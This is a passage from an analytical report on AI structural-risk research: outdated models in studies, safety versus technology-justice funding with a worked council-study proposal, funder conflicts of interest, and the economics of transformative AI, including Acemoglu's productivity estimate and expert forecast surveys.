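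Researchers also often start with an old or cheap model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers and found that the typical one tested models well behind the best available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points on an index of AI capability, slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of testing, so most of the dates are estimates. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the gap was only 3.52 points. Either the estimates exaggerate the problem, or authors who report dates also choose better models.

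About half of the abstracts made claims about "AI" in general, which Gringras and Salahshoor consider a large part of the problem. An accurate result about an old model misleads a minister who reads it as a statement about what AI can do today.

Findings age at different rates. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) found that the newest model named in its sample of 40 publications was typically about nine months old, but it warns against treating slow research as worthless. A 500-day-old study may still be the best account of a particular case, while a 20-day-old benchmark can already mislead. In the planning study, model A's error rate is out of date by month 7. The finding that officers stop checking when they fall behind may hold for years, because it depends on their workload. It could still change if model B is so reliable that checking rarely finds anything, so the article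 should report how often the officers caught mistakes.

The sociologist can protect the study by publishing it in two parts. A preprint with the model's exact version, its settings and the test dates can come out as soon as the tests finish, at around month 8. The journal article can then concentrate on the council. Keeping every prompt and response also matters, because outsiders can't repeat a test once a company retires the model. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined this problem across 5,242 papers, and classed a paper as rapidly outdated if its model disappeared within two years of publication. Models whose weights anyone can download don't disappear in this way, but the council may not be using one.

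### The case for the fast, informal system

According to Transformer, AI safety researchers have built a parallel system in which people can train, find funding and publish without leaving the field. Many live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. The worry is that a few ideas come to dominate because everyone hears them from the same people, and that the public will not trust research that outsiders have never reviewed.

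The system does have advantages. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world." Forum posts are free to read, and a serious mistake can attract a public correction the same day. Conference review isn't always careful. Reviewers in machine learning are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them have handed their reviewing to ChatGPT that ICML, a leading conference, publicly condemned the practice. Computer scientists of every kind now rely on preprints, not just safety researchers.

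Some of Transformer's readers disputed the charge of insularity. One said the criticism was a few years out of date, since training programmes now recruit well beyond effective altruism and safety research takes place in companies, government institutes, universities and start-ups. Another said that most scholars in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, publish at mainstream conferences. A third said that academics spend years on tiny, predictable advances that nobody reads about. These comments are anecdotal, but it is worth asking how AI safety compares with an ordinary academic discipline. Economists, for example, don't look very open to outsiders in the citation figures of Fourcade and colleagues.

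The defence is more persuasive for some questions than for others. A new way to bypass a model's safeguards is urgent, and people who build models can check it within hours. A claim that states became democratic because they needed taxpayers is not urgent in that sense, and few forum readers know the literature well enough to check it easily. Quick comments from the wrong experts are little better than no review. For work on structural risk, it makes sense to post early for comments and still send the historical or political part to specialists.

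### Posts, fellowships and access to models

Most openings are easier for technical researchers to use. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that the programme's admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's. The Centre for the Governance of AI takes political scientists and economists, and the PIBBSS fellowship was designed to bring researchers who study natural and social systems into AI safety. These programmes generally last about three months. That is long enough to write a policy paper or meet collaborators, but the planning study needed four months in the council offices alone.

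Fellowships are also riskier for assistant professors than for doctoral students, who can take a summer away fairly easily. An assistant professor who spends two years moving between short posts may return shortly before a tenure review with several widely read reports but no journal article. Safety organisations could reduce this risk by offering longer appointments that academics can hold alongside a university post.

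For much research on structural risk, access to models is less scarce than access to organisations that use AI and to companies' records of how people use it. Gringras and Salahshoor want funders to pay for access to the strongest models, which would help researchers now testing free versions but would not give them access to either the organisations or the records. Access to models also varies within AI companies, and Transformer reports that some employees say they have little more than academics do.

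### Barriers that institutions could remove

Departments can act most easily. Before hiring someone to study AI, a department could put in writing how much a conference paper, a public dataset or a report for a government institute will count. It could also stop the tenure clock during a fellowship, and ask both a computer scientist and a sociologist to assess the candidate. Candidates should ask for these terms before signing, because they have much less leverage afterwards.

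Journals could make more use of registered reports, in which reviewers judge the question and the method before the results exist. Reviewers would then have approved the planning study's method before month 4, and the release of model B would not have put publication in doubt. Editors could also accept a short, dated note on a newer model instead of a repeat of the whole study. Gringras and Salahshoor offer a 13-item checklist for reporting which model researchers tested and how. Computing conferences that want work on power could recruit reviewers who know how to assess interview and archival research, and tell them that criticism of the computing community is not in itself a flaw.

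AI companies could keep retired models available to approved researchers, or at least give a year's notice before withdrawing them. They could also let visiting social scientists publish without approval from the communications department, and review drafts only for security and personal data, by a set deadline. Companies have little reason to offer this to someone who may conclude that they have too much power. Researchers studying whether they do should plan to work without their help, using court records, government contracts and interviews with former staff.

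## Paying for joint work

Researchers who study AI companies without the companies' help need funding from elsewhere. Much of the private money comes from two groups of donors who choose projects very differently. AI safety funders compare the world's problems and ask where a dollar would do the most good. Technology-justice funders, who treat AI as a matter of rights and power, start with the people AI affects and the organisations that represent them.

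### What each group pays for

The largest safety funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* lists three tests for a cause: importance (how many it affects, and how badly), neglectedness (how little others spend on it) and tractability (whether money can bring progress). Lead poisoning passed all three, since it kills over 1.5 million people a year, attracted only $10–15 million in annual donations, and there are proven ways to prevent it. Over time Coefficient has given more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability, which it found hard to predict.

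The main technology-justice effort is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that in October 2025 promised $500 million over five years. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the members, including Ford, Omidyar Network and Mozilla, and five priorities: democracy, education, culture, work and security. The coalition does not rank these by scale. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, said the stakes were too high to leave the decisions to a few companies, which is close to a statement about structural risk.

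Safety funders now have far more to spend. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than Humanity AI would spend in three years at an even pace. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, will direct about $350 million in 2026, up from $60 million, though it got this figure by doubling the first-half total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, made 89 grants totaling about $35 million in 2025.

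Little AI safety funding goes to structural risk. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who has previously asked social scientists to help with AI safety. But just 1% of Coefficient's expected total for 2026 would equal all of MacArthur's first set of grants in support of Humanity AI.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, and the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* show how the two approaches differ for applicants.

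| | Coefficient's AI governance call | MacArthur's first Humanity AI grants |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for a first grant | $500,000 to $2 million each |
| Duration | One or two years, then possible renewal | Part of a five-year initiative |
| Recipients | Anyone, but preferably people with a track record and an established institution | Universities, think tanks and research institutes, such as AI Now and Brookings |
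| Typical purpose | Answering a question that bears on catastrophic risk | Informing policy, convening people, supporting journalists |
| Aim | A lower chance of catastrophe | More say for the public in how AI is built and used |

Neither funder can easily measure progress towards its aim. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists successes including tests of dangerous capabilities that national AI institutes have adopted, and a report by the training programme MATS that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. These show influence and growth, but not that a catastrophe has become less likely. MacArthur's announcement describes what each grant is for, such as $2 million for a forum on AI and social science at the London School of Economics, and sets no targets.

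Coefficient also moves fast. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It also has a team planning for transformative AI to arrive within a few years, so it may hesitate to fund two years of fieldwork, although it thinks most of its work is worth doing even if the technology takes longer.

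### One proposal, two applications

Suppose a sociologist and a machine learning researcher want $600,000 over two years to study whether 12 local councils could still govern without the AI model that drafts their decisions on housing and planning permission. They would add deliberate errors to practice cases, count how many the staff catch, and interview staff and residents about real errors that got through.

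As it stands, the proposal would probably fail Coefficient's test. The governance call excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophic risk, and harms such as a wrongly refused loft conversion are not catastrophic. The team would have to present councils as an early, observable case of a state handing its decisions to AI, and explain how the results could reduce the chance of people losing control of more powerful systems. Applicants also had to show a track record and sound judgment, name the main ways the project could go wrong, and justify the budget. The proposed budget of $300,000 a year is about the right size. The councils share a model and might all fail at once, and the team could argue that this kind of problem is neglected because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers on such problems that joined the two fields.

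The proposal to Humanity AI would fit under democracy or work, but it should start with the residents and staff. A tenants' group and a public-sector union might receive part of the budget and help choose which decisions to study.

| Part of the proposal | Version for Coefficient | Version for Humanity AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does human oversight weaken as models improve? | Who suffers from the errors, and can they challenge them? |
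| Partners | A government AI institute | A tenants' group and a union |
| Main product | The caseload at which staff stop catching errors | A guide to appeals and model terms for buying software |
| Sign of success | National rules require a level of oversight that has passed a test | Councils change their contracts, and residents win appeals |
| What is likely to drop out | Whether residents wanted the software | What would happen with much stronger models |

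The two versions can share the practice cases and the interviews, and the team should refuse to cut either of these, because without them this would be two separate studies. The team could then ask each funder to pay for the parts that only it wants, and tell both about the arrangement. If only one agrees, only part of the project will be funded, so the shared part needs to be worth doing alone. Each version also has to be honest, so a sociologist who thinks that councils can teach us nothing about losing control of AI should not sign an application that says they can.

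Finding a funder that accepts applications may be harder than rewriting the proposal. Coefficient has moved staff from its governance call to finding and filling gaps itself, which probably favours people its staff already know. Its field-building programme still takes applications, but the council study would qualify only if it mainly trained people or built the field. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* puts that programme's average grant at around $300,000. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a new fund that takes applications from anyone, partly to find projects that a funder would not have thought to ask for.

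### Does catastrophe take resources from present harms?

Many ethics researchers believe that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes. A 2023 *Nature* editorial took this position, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes it. The claim could be about public attention or about money, and evidence about one does not show whether the claim is true of the other.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their three online experiments in 2024 involved 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some participants saw five news headlines about AI as an existential threat. Others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in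 the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

The existential headlines made people think AI is more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In every group of the third experiment, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

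One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, the *p*-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger third experiment did not replicate this drop, and instead found a rise of 0.11 points that could easily be chance.

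*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* accepts the finding and argues that fears about AI usually reinforce each other. It also objects to Hoes's description of existential risk as "sci-fi doom", though that phrase makes it unlikely that Hoes is biased towards the safety side. But a rating scale lets people worry about everything at once, while newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of coverage. The experiments are good evidence that hearing about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but they were not designed to study editors, legislators or donors.

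Whether funding for alignment research takes money from ethics research depends on what donors would otherwise have funded. A $1 million gift to alignment research takes $1 million from ethics research if the donor would otherwise have given it to AI Now, but takes nothing if it would have gone to malaria nets. Grant records don't show where the money would otherwise have gone.

Grant data can show whether a funder cut one programme while expanding another. Coefficient does not seem to have paid for AI safety by cutting global health. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that Coefficient added $825 million in 2026 for charities recommended by GiveWell, which works mostly on health in poor countries. Humanity AI also began while safety funding was growing quickly. This is some evidence that total funding is not fixed, but interest in AI may have increased giving to both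 safety and Humanity AI, and Humanity AI might have been larger without the competition. The records are also incomplete. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* warns that many of its figures are guesses and that it counts some money twice because one funder passes it to another.

Funders worried about transformative AI have also put some money into more immediate problems. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient call worth $10–30 million, a small sum next to $1 billion, for research and policy on how AI will affect people's health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries.

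Ethics research could lose people to safety research even if it kept all its donors. Coefficient encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries so that they can compete for talent, and a university fairness lab may be unable to match them. A study of job moves that included interviews about the offers people turned down would test for this better than another count of grants. The claim that safety takes money from ethics is plausible but so far unproven.

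### Donors with a stake in AI

Anthropic's founders could soon have more to give than all the funders above. They have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledges at $37.8 billion, based on the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. The pledges are not legally binding, and much of the money may go to causes such as fighting malaria, but some could go to nonprofits that check AI companies' safety claims. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. He has acknowledged that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for its potential reviewers.

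Existing safety funders also have ties to AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. People also move between funders and companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a researcher making that move promised to stay financially able to leave Anthropic, but recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader asked why someone whose job was to evaluate Anthropic's AI should own any shares in the company.

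Grantees differ in how they handle money from AI companies and their staff. METR, which tests advanced models, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from those companies' employees.

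Criticism grew as Anthropic approached a stock market listing. In September, Torres (2026) warned in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that the listing would send billions of dollars to effective altruism, which Torres considers a dangerous cult. eNCA reported in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that by November the movement was trying to answer its critics in the press. Later that month, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists were too closely tied to the AI industry to restrain it and too willing to let AI take charge of the future. Williams wanted humanists to lead instead.

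In October, Alexander (2026) had already answered a cruder charge, that companies invent the danger for profit, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. This is a good reply to the charge of insincerity, but Williams's complaint is about dependence. Donors can sincerely fear AI and still avoid paying for work that would hurt a company they own or admire. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which wants AI development to stop, says this is why Coefficient did not fund the group. Outsiders cannot check this, because a funder may reject an applicant for many other reasons.

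Others expect the money to do good. The philosopher Leif Wenar, a severe critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that Anthropic's employees seemed morally motivated and would mostly honour their pledges. He would be enthusiastic if they spent the money on improving their own industry, but warned that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky.

Technology-justice funders have conflicts too. In 2024 Ford, Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation bought Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* gives the sums as $5 million, $1.5 million and $1 million. Omidyar Network (2024) said its purchase supported safe and responsible AI. Ford's purchase was about 0.03% of its $16 billion in assets, which is hardly enough to influence a grant, though the shares have probably risen a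 great deal since. Humanity AI also gave $500,000 to the Partnership on AI, which brings together industry, academic and civil society organisations.

Funders who own no shares can also bias research. A safety funder has little reason to pay for a study that might find AI unimportant, and a justice funder may not look for evidence that the councils' software treats tenants more fairly than the staff did.

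A team working on structural risk should at least publish its donors and each donor's share of its funding, and keep funders out of decisions about what to publish. It should also avoid relying on a single funder. Many of Coefficient's main grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source, so each dollar from elsewhere can allow them to accept about one more from Coefficient's main donors. A small grant from a technology-justice foundation could therefore let the team raise about twice that amount in total. It would also make the team harder to dismiss as a mouthpiece for either side.

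### Funders that could support both

SFF comes closest to judging a joint proposal by both standards. In 2024 it added two specialised panels, for fairness and freedom, to its main one, according to SFF's *S-Process Tracks*. All three panels consider every eligible application that arrives on time. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár, who measured how rarely the two fields engage with each other, among the 2025 fairness evaluators. Longterm Wiki lists a 2025 grant of $170,000 to Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell. But the main panel has the largest budget, $10–20 million for 2026, and most of SFF's grants go to reducing existential risk.

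Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, is a good fit for academics. It made 27 AI safety grants worth about $10 million in 2025, an average of roughly $370,000, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts about $20 million for 2026. Its interests look mainly technical. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* lists a 2026 call offering $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models. A sociologist would probably need a computer scientist to lead the application, and might end up with only a small part in the study.

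Two other safety funders have wider interests. Macroscopic Ventures, which plans to give about $100 million in 2026, supports work on cooperation between advanced AI systems and, separately, on reason and democracy. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes, which include economic impact. It also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a team it funded to study OpenAI's power would have trouble defending its independence.

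National research councils have no shares to protect and already know how to judge social science. In the United States, the National Science Foundation has run a programme on fairness in AI with Amazon and another on safe learning systems with Open Philanthropy, each worth about $20 million. It has therefore supported both AI ethics and AI safety, but in separate programmes. Transformer reports that federal agencies have little interest in alignment research. Councils are also slow, and interdisciplinary proposals tend to do worse with their panels.

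The UK AI Security Institute's systemic safety grants are a better match in subject. They fund research on the institutions and infrastructure where AI is used, as well as on the models. The institute announced £8.5 million for the grants in 2024 and offered up to £200,000 per project in the first round. A grant of that size would pay for about five of the 12 councils, enough to find out whether staff catch the errors before the team seeks funding for the rest. But the institute is part of government, so it isn't neutral about government either. A team that found officials approving whatever the software drafted would be reporting on its funder's colleagues, so it should secure the right to publish before it starts.

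## Bringing in economists

Economists have probably gone further than any other social scientists in studying transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which calls for urgent preparation for it. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, as Lichtenberg reported in *‘We are driving in the fog’* (2026). Most of the signatories did not come from AI safety, and economists came to the subject independently over about ten years.

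### From growth theory to a conference

Growth theorists study why output per person rises over decades, and their models could include AI with little change. For a 2017 conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American network of academic economists, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled AI as one more kind of automation, both in making goods and in producing ideas. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises their result that the effect on growth depends on how easily machines can replace people, on bottlenecks and on how research works. William Nordhaus, better known for the economics of climate change, devised several tests using economic data to see whether growth was approaching a "singularity", after which it would accelerate sharply. His paper, published in 2021, concluded that the singularity was not near.

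Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia built a research programme on the subject. Korinek and Philip Trammell reviewed the models in which growth keeps accelerating. Korinek and Donghyun Suh then worked out scenarios in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse as machines approach general human ability. With scenarios, economists could study the effects without predicting when such machines would arrive. Korinek argued in an NBER article that the consequences were large enough to justify the analysis even though the predictions were very uncertain.

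Korinek, Erik Brynjolfsson and Ajay Agrawal circulated a draft research agenda in November 2024. The published version, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), sets out nine "Grand Challenges", which include decision-making power and safety risks as well as growth and income distribution. In September 2025 the three held an NBER conference at Stanford. According to their introduction to the resulting volume, Brynjolfsson opened the conference by asking speakers to "suspend disbelief", assume that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a data center" existed, and work out what followed for their own specialism. The volume, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (University of Chicago Press, 2026), contains sixteen papers and the discussants' comments.

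### What attracted economists and what kept others away

The models helped most, because a growth theorist could write a paper about AI without learning machine learning. New data made it equally easy for labour economists to contribute. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other workers. Their August 2026 revision put the gap at 19%, though the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced it under a headline that began "No Widespread Displacement". Researchers in Denmark found a similar decline among young workers but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI. Labour economists can join this dispute whatever they think of superintelligence.

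Senior researchers also made the subject respectable. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics, told the 2017 conference that computers would eventually learn to do almost everything people can do, and Joseph Stiglitz, another laureate, co-wrote a chapter of the 2026 volume. The NBER already had a standing group on the digital economy, with funding from the Sloan Foundation and Microsoft, so the organisers did not have to build an institution first. Economists' high status among the social sciences must also have helped.

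The NBER's disclosure statements report that Agrawal receives speaking and consulting fees and sits on two company boards, and that industry partly funds Brynjolfsson's laboratory. Both would benefit if people thought AI was important, which is a reason to check their assumptions, though The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* reports that Daron Acemoglu, the best-known sceptic about AI's economic effects, also signed the July statement.

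Most economists stayed away because they saw little to explain. Productivity statistics had barely moved, and earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to affect them. According to a press report quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), most economists still saw little evidence of disruption but were starting to take the possibility seriously. A month before the July statement, *The Wall Street Journal* asked 16 leading economists about jobs. Half expected no net change, five expected losses and three gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). An economist could give any of those answers and still sign a statement that AI "may" transform the economy.

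### Acemoglu's calculation

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The formula has only two terms:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

For the share of tasks, Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of American work, weighted by economic value. A study of computer vision suggested that firms would find it profitable to automate only 23% of such tasks within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6%.

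For the cost saving, early experiments with AI assistants implied that they cut labour costs by about 27%. Labour accounts for a little over half the total cost of the tasks, so the overall saving was 14.4%. The estimate is therefore

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066,

or 0.66% over ten years. In a $30 trillion economy, that would be worth about $200 billion a year by the end of the decade, but it adds only about 0.07 percentage points to annual growth. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments had used tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and preferred a figure below 0.53%.

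The arithmetic is sound for small changes, but the answer depends heavily on the inputs. If firms automated every exposed task, the gain would be 2.9%. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) put newer estimates of both terms into Acemoglu's framework and projected a gain of 1.5% by 2035. Aghion and Simon Bunel also started from estimates of which tasks AI could do, and got 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year. The top of their range is almost twenty times Acemoglu's figure.

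*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a forum post, objects that Acemoglu claimed to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but left out the most important ones, above all its use in research. The criticism is fair, but it applies more to the title of his paper than to his estimate. He was estimating the value of doing existing tasks more cheaply within ten years, and a formula for one-off savings cannot describe a technology that speeds up the invention of other technologies.

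### When machines can do every task

Suppose that making a product takes 100 hours of human work and that every task is necessary. If AI does some of the tasks for free and the workers move to the rest, the remaining tasks limit output.

| Share of the work AI can do | Human hours left per product | Most that output can rise |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 95.4 | 1.05 times |
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 95% | 5 | 20 times |
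| 99% | 1 | 100 times |
| 100% | 0 | No limit set by labour |

Even if AI did Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks for free, output would rise by only about 5%. The gap between his estimate and the explosive forecasts therefore comes mainly from the share of tasks automated, not the saving on each. Raising that share from 95% to 99% increases output far more than raising it from 5% to 9%, because the remaining human tasks limit output. The example exaggerates this a little by making every task indispensable. If customers can switch from human-made products to machine-made ones, the remaining human work limits output less.

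Today, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains, because somebody has to operate them. At 100% automation, machines would need no operators, so output would be proportional to the number of machines. Suppose a dollar's worth of machines produces 40 cents of output a year, society reinvests half of that output, and 5 cents' worth of the machines wears out. The stock of machines, and therefore the economy, would then grow by 15% a year for as long as people kept reinvesting at that rate.

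Automated research could make growth accelerate. Let *T* be the level of technology, and assume that the amount of AI research grows in step with it. Discoveries also get harder to make, so that research at level *T* is less productive by a factor of *T* to the power *b*. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to

*T*<sup>1−*b*</sup>.

If *b* is below 1, each advance speeds up the next and growth explodes. If *b* is exactly 1, growth is fast but steady, and if it is above 1, growth slows. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites a 2026 paper by Davidson that finds the conditions for an explosion hard to meet.

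In the NBER volume, Benjamin Jones argues that experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would hold innovation back even if intelligence were unlimited, and that AI able to do a broad range of tasks would matter more than AI that is brilliant at a few. If he is right, whether superintelligence is coming may matter less than which tasks AI can do. An economist and a safety researcher could each list the tasks in drug development or power-plant construction that they expect people still to do in 2035, and see where their lists differ.

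Full automation can make a society rich while making its workers unimportant. Pascual Restrepo's chapter shows wages converging on the cost of the computing power that would replace a worker, while labour's share of income approaches zero even if people keep some jobs. In a 2024 model by Korinek, productivity grows by more than 18% a year and wages collapse unless somebody redistributes the gains. Both are mathematical versions of a premise of gradual disempowerment, that economies could stop depending on human work.

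### Economists and AI experts in 2026

Acemoglu's inputs are now dated. They came from experiments with early chatbots and guesses about what GPT-4 could do. By October 2026, Irwin and Brown (2026), in *Robot economists' rise*, described AI as "shockingly good" at much of the work economists produce. Evidence of a productivity boom is harder to find. 凤凰网 (2026), a Chinese news site citing Bloomberg, reports that big banks put American growth at 2.6% in 2026 and expect 1.9% to 2.5% in 2027, partly because AI investment is passing its period of fastest growth. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI it runs makes anyone more productive, so strong growth during a construction boom does not refute Acemoglu. Macroeconomists in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) named a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next recession.

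Forecasts offer a better comparison. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists and 52 AI experts between October 2025 and February 2026. About half of the AI experts came from AI companies and half from policy institutes. Respondents were asked for their overall forecasts, then for forecasts assuming "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. On average, economists gave that scenario a 14% chance.

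| Median forecast | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth to 2030, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| The same, with rapid AI progress | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Annual GDP growth in the late 2040s, with rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults in the labour force in 2050, with rapid progress | 55% | 54% |
| Unemployment in 2050, with rapid progress | 6% | 8% |
| Labour's share of output in 2050, with rapid progress | 45% | 40% |

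The two groups are much closer than they appear in public arguments about AI, and neither expects growth near the 15% of the fully automated economy described above. Economists expect productivity to grow 1.2% a year to 2030, up from 0.97% in 2025. Not all of that increase is due to AI, but it is about three times the increase in Acemoglu's calculation.

Economists' growth forecasts for the rapid-progress scenario look low. If AI could do only half of all tasks, for free, output would double, as shown earlier. Spread over 25 years, that would add about 2.8 points to annual growth, but economists forecast only one extra point. Part of the difference arises because the scenario requires AI only to match human costs, not to work for free. For the rest, economists mostly cited shortages of energy and chips and slow adoption, comparing AI to electricity and the personal computer. They may be right,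 but AI that can do most research and office work might also help firms adopt it, which electric motors could not do.

Karger and colleagues also examined what economists disagree about by breaking down the spread in forecasts of growth to 2030. About 84% of it came from individual economists being unsure of their own forecasts. Disagreement about what a given level of AI progress would do to the economy accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about how likely rapid progress was accounted for just 0.3%. By contrast, Tom Cunningham, another organiser of the July statement, had argued that people disagree about the AI and not about the economics.

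The 0.3% is somewhat too low because the calculation combined the slow and moderate scenarios, and so counted disagreement over which of the two is likelier as disagreement about economics. But economists' median growth forecasts for the two differ by only 0.6 points, so this cannot explain much of the 16.1%. A more serious problem is that respondents could interpret "rapid" differently. One might picture machines doing 80% of all work and another 99%, which would have different economic effects in a model with bottlenecks. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it is small, because respondents' written explanations described similar AI systems.

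The sample is another weakness. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey, and two of the 69 economists in the final sample came from the group of famous economists. Respondents also saw charts of past growth while answering, which may have pulled their forecasts towards past rates. A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability but made similar economic forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on a later wave, in which forecasters thought that rapid progress could double GDP growth in advanced economies.

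### What economics takes as given

Karger and colleagues asked respondents to estimate the effects of six policies, including a universal basic income, and to ignore the political conditions under which anyone might adopt them. Economists often do this to isolate a policy's effect, and it is sensible. But it leaves out the question Kulveit and colleagues raised about gradual disempowerment, which is whether a government that no longer needs its citizens' work would still pay them. In Korinek's model, workers are safe if somebody redistributes, but the model does not cover who would make that happen.

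Culture gets even less attention. Growth models usually treat what people want as fixed, though AI companions and AI-written news could change it. The NBER also bars policy recommendations from its publications, so the volume can analyse a tax but not recommend it.

Several economists study parts of what the standard models omit. Acemoglu shared the 2024 Nobel prize for research on how political institutions form and affect prosperity, but the two-term formula leaves out institutions. In the NBER volume, Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig revisit Friedrich Hayek's argument that markets beat central planners because useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people. If AI can collect and process that knowledge, central control might become more efficient than markets, and who controlled the AI would matter enormously. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton show how a country that imports AI from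 a monopolist could lose jobs and purchasing power together. Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet model an "informational collapse", in which AI spreads information so well that nobody earns enough from producing it. Betsey Stevenson asks where people would find meaning without work, and looks for clues in how women found purpose outside the home after machines took over much of the housework.

Charles Jones's chapter comes closest to AI safety. Government agencies in the United States commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that price, a person should be willing to give up $100,000, more than a year's output per head, to avoid a 1% risk of dying. Jones applies this reasoning to existential risk and estimates that society should probably spend over 1% of GDP a year on reducing it. His baseline estimate is about 16%. For the United States, 1% would be roughly $300 billion,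 some 300 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The result depends on how much safety the money can buy, which nobody knows. The method also gives every death the same value whatever caused it, and has no obvious way to price a future in which everyone survives without having any say in it.

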